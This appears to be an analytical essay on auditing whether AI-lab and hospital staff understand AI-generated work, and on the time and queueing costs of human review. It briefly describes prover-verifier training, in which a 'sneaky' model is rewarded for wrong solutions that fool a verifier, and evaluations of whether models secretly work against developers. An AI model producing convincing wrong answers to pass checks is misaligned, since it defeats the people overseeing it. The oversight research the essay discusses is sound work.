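Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which the AI model Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that trains many variants of a model, gives each a combined score and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague checks and finds that the code fills in an unfinished run's missing results with the median from finished runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody present knows whether one has. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

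In the other case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, repeats the test and reports only the second, normal result. The engineer doesn't know the cause, but names three possibilities and explains why finding out wasn't worth a two-day delay. When pressed, the engineer admits they can't justify leaving out the first result. The team passes, with recommendations. Bodkin and colleagues consider the omission a mistake of scientific judgement by someone who understood the work, and they don't want audits to give people a reason to hide such mistakes.

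Auditors may find this distinction hard to apply. The engineer wrongly believed that repeating the test had shown the reported figures to be safe. The rules also list "meaningfully incorrect" answers about key findings as grounds for failure, so a stricter auditor could have failed the engineer for the same answers.

### The minimum for meaningful oversight

Comprehension audits put into practice a principle from *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Lin, Ge and colleagues argue that below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, people still approve an AI system's work but no longer oversee it. They call this state "empty oversight".

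People above the threshold can find faults in an answer that sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning without AI when something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one does not make up for being bad at another. The hospital's reviewer would have to notice the missing allergy checks, work out during the night which orders had gone through without them, and know when to halt the migration.

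This standard is lower than being able to do the whole job by hand. For example, Lin and colleagues do not expect doctors to diagnose patients without AI, but do expect them to know how to draw up a list of possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to escalate a case.

*Position* also claims that oversight often collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually. In ordinary cases, the AI system makes up for what people no longer know, so the loss appears only when something unusual happens. This explains why a loss could go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the loss is sudden, because a gradual decline could stay hidden in the same way. The paper argues for a threshold but reports no experiment and does not measure where the threshold lies. If oversight declines gradually, there is no natural pass mark, and someone has to choose one.

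When someone cannot reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues advise the organisation to redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it. A hospital whose reviewers keep failing on the same kind of plan could do any of these instead of testing them again.

### Setting a pass mark

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on the person, the object and the purpose. A reviewer's purpose is to decide whether a plan should go ahead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists things this requires besides understanding the plan, such as anticipating unintended outcomes and keeping track of what the agent has already done. A pass mark should be based on how well a reviewer has to do these things, rather than set at a round number such as 80%.

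Bodkin and colleagues use words such as "adequately" and "important" rather than numbers. They criticise proposals to measure the automation of AI research for not defining what level would be too high, but their own standard leaves a similar decision to the auditors. Some vagueness may be unavoidable. In a survey they cite, one AI researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying risk.

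For a scored check, the hospital can derive the pass mark from the cost of each error. Let *D* be the average harm from passing a reviewer who doesn't understand the plan, and *F* the average cost of failing one who does. If reviewers with a certain score understand the plan with probability *p*, passing them is better on average when (1 − *p*)*D* is less than *pF*, which means

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*)

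For a change that staff can easily reverse, a false pass and a false fail might do about equal harm, so *p* only has to exceed 50%. For a plan that deletes the old database, a false pass might do 19 times as much harm as a false fail, so *p* has to exceed 95%.

The hospital can estimate *p* by trying the questions on people whose understanding it knows from other evidence, such as a long rehearsal. Suppose the results are these:

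| Score out of 20 | Share who understood the plan | Reversible change | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 | 30% | Fail | Fail |
| 14–16 | 70% | Pass | Fail |
| 17–18 | 90% | Pass | Fail |
| 19–20 | 97% | Pass | Pass |

The pass mark would then be 14 for the reversible change and 19 for the deletion. These marks are right only if the hospital's reviewers resemble the people in the trial. If fewer of them understand their plans, the same score is weaker evidence of understanding. The hospital still has to decide how bad each error is, but doctors and engineers can discuss that openly. A reviewer who misses the question about allergy checks should fail regardless of their total score.

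Without a trial, the hospital can set the pass mark using the Angoff method. Several engineers separately estimate how likely a barely acceptable reviewer would be to answer each question correctly. If their average estimates for ten questions add up to 7.4, the pass mark is rounded up to 8. The result is still a judgement, but large differences between the engineers' estimates would show that they disagree about what reviewers need to know.

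### Objections and replies

Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access have a reason to pass its staff. Bodkin and colleagues would prohibit conflicts of interest and have an outside body supervise the auditors. Ideally, they would also make audits mandatory and not let the lab choose its auditor.

Recent events strengthen this objection. Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside examiner working inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential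 information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A comprehension audit relies mainly on what employees say, so under the same terms OpenAI could keep much of the evidence for a failure out of a public report.

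Evaluation teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that the six researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, cannot audit all of Anthropic and will struggle even to keep up with its documents. Random sampling reduces the workload, but auditors too busy to prepare will ask easy questions.

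Another objection is that staff will become scapegoats for systems they could not have understood. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Under the proposal, an executive must make sure the team remedies a failure, and the lab may not punish individuals or hold the result against them in performance reviews.

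Staff have to believe these promises before they will admit what they don't know. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an honest audit harder even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

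Competition may also lead labs to weaken the audits, since a lab that stops work after a failure loses time to rivals. Bodkin and colleagues reply that lab leaders have their own reasons to want staff who understand the work, but they think the strongest protection is rules that bind every lab. Voluntary promises have already proved fragile. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

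Finally, audits might discourage useful work by making staff prefer whatever is easy to explain. The proposal reduces this risk by exempting model internals and not failing teams for scientific mistakes they understand. A team can therefore pursue a result that nobody can explain if it can say what it did and how it checked the result. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an international standard for managing innovation as evidence that formal procedures are compatible with inventive work, but this evidence is weak because a standard can exist without helping anyone invent anything.

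Some researchers would avoid all these difficulties by having AI systems check each other's work without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid, but want strong evidence that it is safe before it replaces human understanding.

### A pilot in which everyone passes

Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried their audits at a lab, and they describe the grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop any work. They acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were ineffective.

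Suppose all 22 audits in a pilot end in a pass. This happens 64% of the time if staff misunderstand 2% of contributions and the audit catches every case, and just as often if staff misunderstand 40% and the audit catches only one case in 20.

One of the pilot's criteria for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each subject. This criterion could also mislead, because if 95% of ratings are passes, two auditors who gave passes at random at that rate would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The pilot should therefore measure how much more often the auditors agree than they would by chance.

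As with written questions, a better test would include people known not to understand the work. The lab could have engineers from another team study a contribution for a day and then present it as their own. The lab would have to withhold the records of who did the work from the auditors, and tell them only that some groups might be impostors. If many of the impostors passed, the audit would be too weak. Bodkin and colleagues don't include such a test among the outcomes they plan to measure.

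### What a regulator can rely on today

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly aims to make oversight possible. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" (quoted in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, 2024). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), citing a late draft of the Act, explains that providers must enable the people in charge to stay alert to over-reliance on the system and to override its output. Enabling people to do these things is different from requiring them to show that they understand the system.

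Regulators could still ask for a demonstration when they check compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which might ask whether overseers have had adequate training, with an experiment that measures whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, users also want evidence beyond a recorded approval. Neither source is official guidance.

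Article 14 also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"). Bodkin and colleagues add that rules tied to public deployment do not address the risks of models that labs use only internally.

The voluntary promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 go further in one respect, because they would bring outside evaluators into the labs. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training and speak with staff. This access would make comprehension audits possible, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company promised to have anyone test what its staff understand. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions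 and whether the safeguards would detect it.

Bodkin and colleagues cite Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as examples of regulation leading labs to adopt more safety procedures. But they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued work depend on staff demonstrating their understanding. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports state laws and calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules would depend on what a model can do, so a regulator that wanted proof of what the model's developers understand would have to require it separately.

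## What checks cost in time and throughput

Requiring reviewers to prove their understanding, as a regulator or hospital might, takes working hours and causes delays. Reviewers get through fewer plans, and examiners have less time for other skilled work.

### A simple model

A reviewer's average time per plan is

*r* + *q*(*c* + *f t*)

Here *r* is the time for ordinary review, *q* the share of plans checked, *c* the time a check takes, *f* the share of checks failed, and *t* the time to repair a failure, for example by studying the plan again and answering new questions.

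In this invented example, a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 30 for an ordinary review, so without checks they handle 12 plans. A check takes 20 minutes. One in five ends in failure, which takes another 30 minutes to repair, so each check adds 26 minutes on average. An examiner also spends 60 minutes preparing each check and 20 minutes holding it.

| Share of plans checked | Reviewer's time per plan | Plans a day | Examiner's time a day |
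|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 12 | 0 |
| One in ten | 32.6 min | 11.0 | 88 min |
| All | 56 min | 6.4 | 514 min |

Checking every plan nearly halves the number of plans a reviewer can handle, and it takes more of the examiner's time than of the reviewer's. If examiners also have 360 minutes a day, the hospital needs ten of them for every seven reviewers, not counting second attempts. The total working time per plan rises from 30 minutes to 136.

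Ordinary review may also take longer, because reviewers who expect questions will probably read more carefully, which is partly the purpose of the checks. If that raises *r* from 30 minutes to 45, checking one plan in ten leaves time for 7.6 plans a day instead of 11. AI authorship may also add work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

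### The hours in an oral audit

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of lab staff's time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. Two auditors would work full-time for three months, spending two weeks learning about the lab and then completing about two audits a week. Most of the staff time, 132 hours, comes from four people attending a 90-minute meeting for each audit. The staff figure excludes introducing the auditors to the lab and giving them access to its systems.

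These are estimates for a method nobody has tried. The pilot would test whether auditors can prepare within their allotted time in at least 90% of cases. If they need twice as long, two auditors would complete about 50 audits a year instead of 100.

An audit takes far longer than the minute or two that teach-back adds to a clinic visit, but it covers research that may have taken a team weeks. Seven hours is about 2% of the time four people work in two weeks. The auditors' 45 hours are harder to find because few people have the necessary expertise, so Bodkin and colleagues expect the method to be difficult to extend beyond the leading labs.

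### Why delay rises steeply near full load

Plans arrive unevenly and take different amounts of time. When several arrive together, a reviewer with little time to spare needs days to catch up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this kind of work. If items arrive at random and a single person or team handles them, the average wait before work on an item begins is

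*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*²) / 2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the load (the share of available time that the work takes up), *m* is the average time per item, and *v* is the standard deviation of those times divided by their average. The first term is 1 at a load of 50%, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%.

The next table applies this to the invented reviewer, assuming that *v* is 1. The waits are in minutes of working time.

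| Plans arriving per day | No checks | One in ten checked | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 27 | 196 |
| 6 | 30 | 39 | 784 |
| 7 | 42 | 56 | The backlog keeps growing |

When the hospital checks every plan, going from five plans a day to six raises the wait from about half a working day to more than two days. With seven, the reviewer falls behind by about 0.6 plans a day and has 11 plans waiting after 20 working days. The hospital should therefore leave reviewers some spare time, even if it looks wasteful.

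### When an AI system outpaces its reviewers

An AI system can write plans in minutes, so it can easily produce more than people can check. Then either the queue grows or reviewers spend less time on each plan. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for busy reviewers to let more drafts through unread and look less closely at the rest, because every minute they spend on one draft delays all the others.

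*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that wanted to double the number merged per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

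Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merge. This is elapsed time, so it doesn't show that reviewers worked 20% longer on them. The company kept up mainly by having work bypass its human reviewers, which its measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, did not show. A compulsory comprehension check would have made bypassing them harder, and more work would have had to wait.

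*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, would limit how much work reviewers accept. It cites Little's law, under which the average delay equals the backlog divided by the completion rate. With 32 plans waiting and 6.4 completed a day, a new plan takes five working days. A limit forces the organisation to decide openly which plans get reviewed, instead of letting the quality of review fall unnoticed, though it doesn't add capacity. The hospital could then put the medication plan ahead of the canteen's. If it adds a route for urgent plans, that route needs its own limit, or a second queue will form there.

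### Plans that nobody can pass a check on

Reviewers sometimes can't repair a failure, although the simple model assumes they always can. Suppose two reviewers in turn read a plan, fail the check, study the plan again and fail again. Each spends 100 minutes, and the hospital then abandons the plan.

The check is meant to block bad plans, but if the blocked plan was sound, the hospital loses whatever advantage that plan had over the next best one. Similarly, a Go program limited to moves that experts understand would have missed AlphaGo's Move 37.

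Software research has recorded abandoned proposals, but for different reasons. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests written by coding agents. Of these, 28.3% merged instantly, but the agents, rather than the reviewers, often gave up when reviewers gave subjective feedback. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that merged hardly changed, so the extra work did not lead to more abandoned proposals. But the company had relaxed its human review, so this result doesn't show what would happen under a strict check.

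The hospital can measure the loss by keeping a list of the plans it gives up and asking an outside specialist to study a few of them each quarter, without a deadline. If most are sound, the hospital needs clearer plans, better-trained reviewers or a less strict check.

### Plans made simpler

A hospital can also avoid failures by asking for plans that are easier to understand, but these may work less well. The closest measurements come from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate, but their solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

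The researchers then tried training a model to write solutions that are easy to check:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is rewarded for wrong solutions that do.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats.

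By the end of training, people could judge the model's helpful solutions as well as those it wrote before training, and the model solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a difference the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the easier-to-check model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness, so the easier-to-check model made twice as many errors.

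With this method, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions when the verifier had only one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work at all. If reviewers are also too weak to check a plan, simplifying it may not help.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without making them less accurate. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for the researchers' version of the older method. Kim and Lee suggest that the older method may have done so badly partly because their version gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether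 people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The translator was trained to keep the final answer but not the reasoning behind it. A translation of the hospital plan could similarly give the correct result, that all records will be in the new database, but omit the gap in allergy checks. Examiners should therefore ask about the steps that will run, not a simplified account of them.

The maths results don't measure how much worse a simpler plan would be, and sometimes it would be better. For example, the hospital could keep the wards on paper until it has copied every record. If that takes six hours instead of two, the wards stay on paper four hours longer, but no doctor uses a system that can't check for allergies.

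### What checks can save

A check can also save time by catching a fault early. If a reviewer notices the missing allergy records before the migration, an engineer can reorder the steps in perhaps ten minutes. If nobody notices until the next day, staff might have to go through 300 orders at five minutes each, or 25 hours of work. In the invented example, a check takes the reviewer and the examiner a total of 106 minutes. Checks make up for the time they take if about one in 14 prevents such a repair. They never do for a change that staff can undo in half an hour. The calculation leaves out harm to patients, which matters more for the medication plan.

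Preventing a few long repairs can shorten the queue even if it barely changes the average workload. Suppose the reviewer also does the repairs, and without checks 5% of plans come back, each needing ten hours of extra work. The average time per plan is 60 minutes without checks, and 56 minutes if the hospital checks every plan and the checks prevent every repair. If five plans arrive a day and nothing else varies, the average wait is about 14 hours without checks and under two hours with them. If the checks prevent only half the repairs, the average time per plan rises to 71 minutes and the reviewer has almost no time to spare.

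Reviewers who understand a plan may also repair it faster. But the closest evidence, from Balepur and colleagues, is about adding features to code, not repairing faults.

Some evidence suggests that extra review prevents fewer problems than one might hope. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly even as human review declined. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss serious incidents and gradual damage, and automated review may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. But if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, one might have expected a visible rise in reversals.

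According to *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's software delivery research programme DORA, approval by outside boards or senior managers makes software teams perform worse, with no evidence that fewer changes fail. These approvers don't usually have to show that they understand a change, so the finding doesn't directly apply to comprehension checks. An organisation that introduces checks should measure whether failures become rarer, because that is much harder to predict than the delay.

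### Ways to lower the cost

The table compares four ways to reduce the cost of checking every plan, using the same invented reviewer and examiner.

| Measure | Plans a day | Examiner's time a day | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every plan | 6.4 | 514 min | Nearly half the reviewer's capacity |
| Smaller plans | 7.0 | 560 min | A view of how the parts interact |
| Checks only for irreversible steps | 9.7 | 210 min | Protection against harmful combinations of reversible steps |
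| A random sample of one in ten | 11.0 | 88 min | A check on the other nine |
| Questions drafted by an AI system | 6.4 | 225 min | Some independence, and some of the examiner's knowledge of the plan |

Dividing a plan into smaller ones saves less time than one might expect. The table assumes that it halves both the share of failures and the time to repair them, but doesn't change the total time for reviewing and checking. Dividing a plan also hides connections between steps. A 40-step plan contains 780 pairs of steps. If the hospital splits it into four ten-step parts and reviews each separately, it considers only 180 of those pairs. The dangerous pair, steps 18 and 23, may be among the other 600.

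Limiting checks to irreversible steps saves more if such steps are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the AI model Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by AI agents, and Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. If each of a plan's 40 steps had that chance independently, about 27% of plans would contain at least one irreversible step, which is the figure used in the table. The true share is probably lower if irreversible steps tend to occur together. The 0.8% also leaves out harm from combinations of actions, because Anthropic looked at actions one at a time. For example, engineers can close the new system again after step 18, but that wouldn't undo a patient's allergic reaction.

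Sampling takes the least time of these measures, but a dangerous plan will usually not be in the sample. The hospital can instead choose which plans to check. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* describes a model that uses simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which pull requests will take the most effort to review. The 20% it selects include 69% of the high-effort ones. But effort isn't the same as danger. Swapping steps 18 and 23, for example, could make a plan dangerous without changing its length.

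Having an AI system draft the questions saves time for the examiner but not for the reviewer. The table is based on the assumption that this cuts preparation from 60 minutes to 15. The savings are limited because the examiner still has to look for dangers the AI system missed and know the plan well enough to ask follow-up questions.

The hospital can combine these measures. If it checks every plan with an irreversible step and one in ten of the others, the reviewer handles about 9.2 plans a day and the examiner needs about 255 minutes, or about 110 if an AI system drafts the questions. For the medication plan, this works only if the person who sorts the plans treats an allergic reaction as irreversible, as well as the deletion at step 31. Otherwise, a version that kept the old database could go ahead unchecked with the same gap in allergy warnings.
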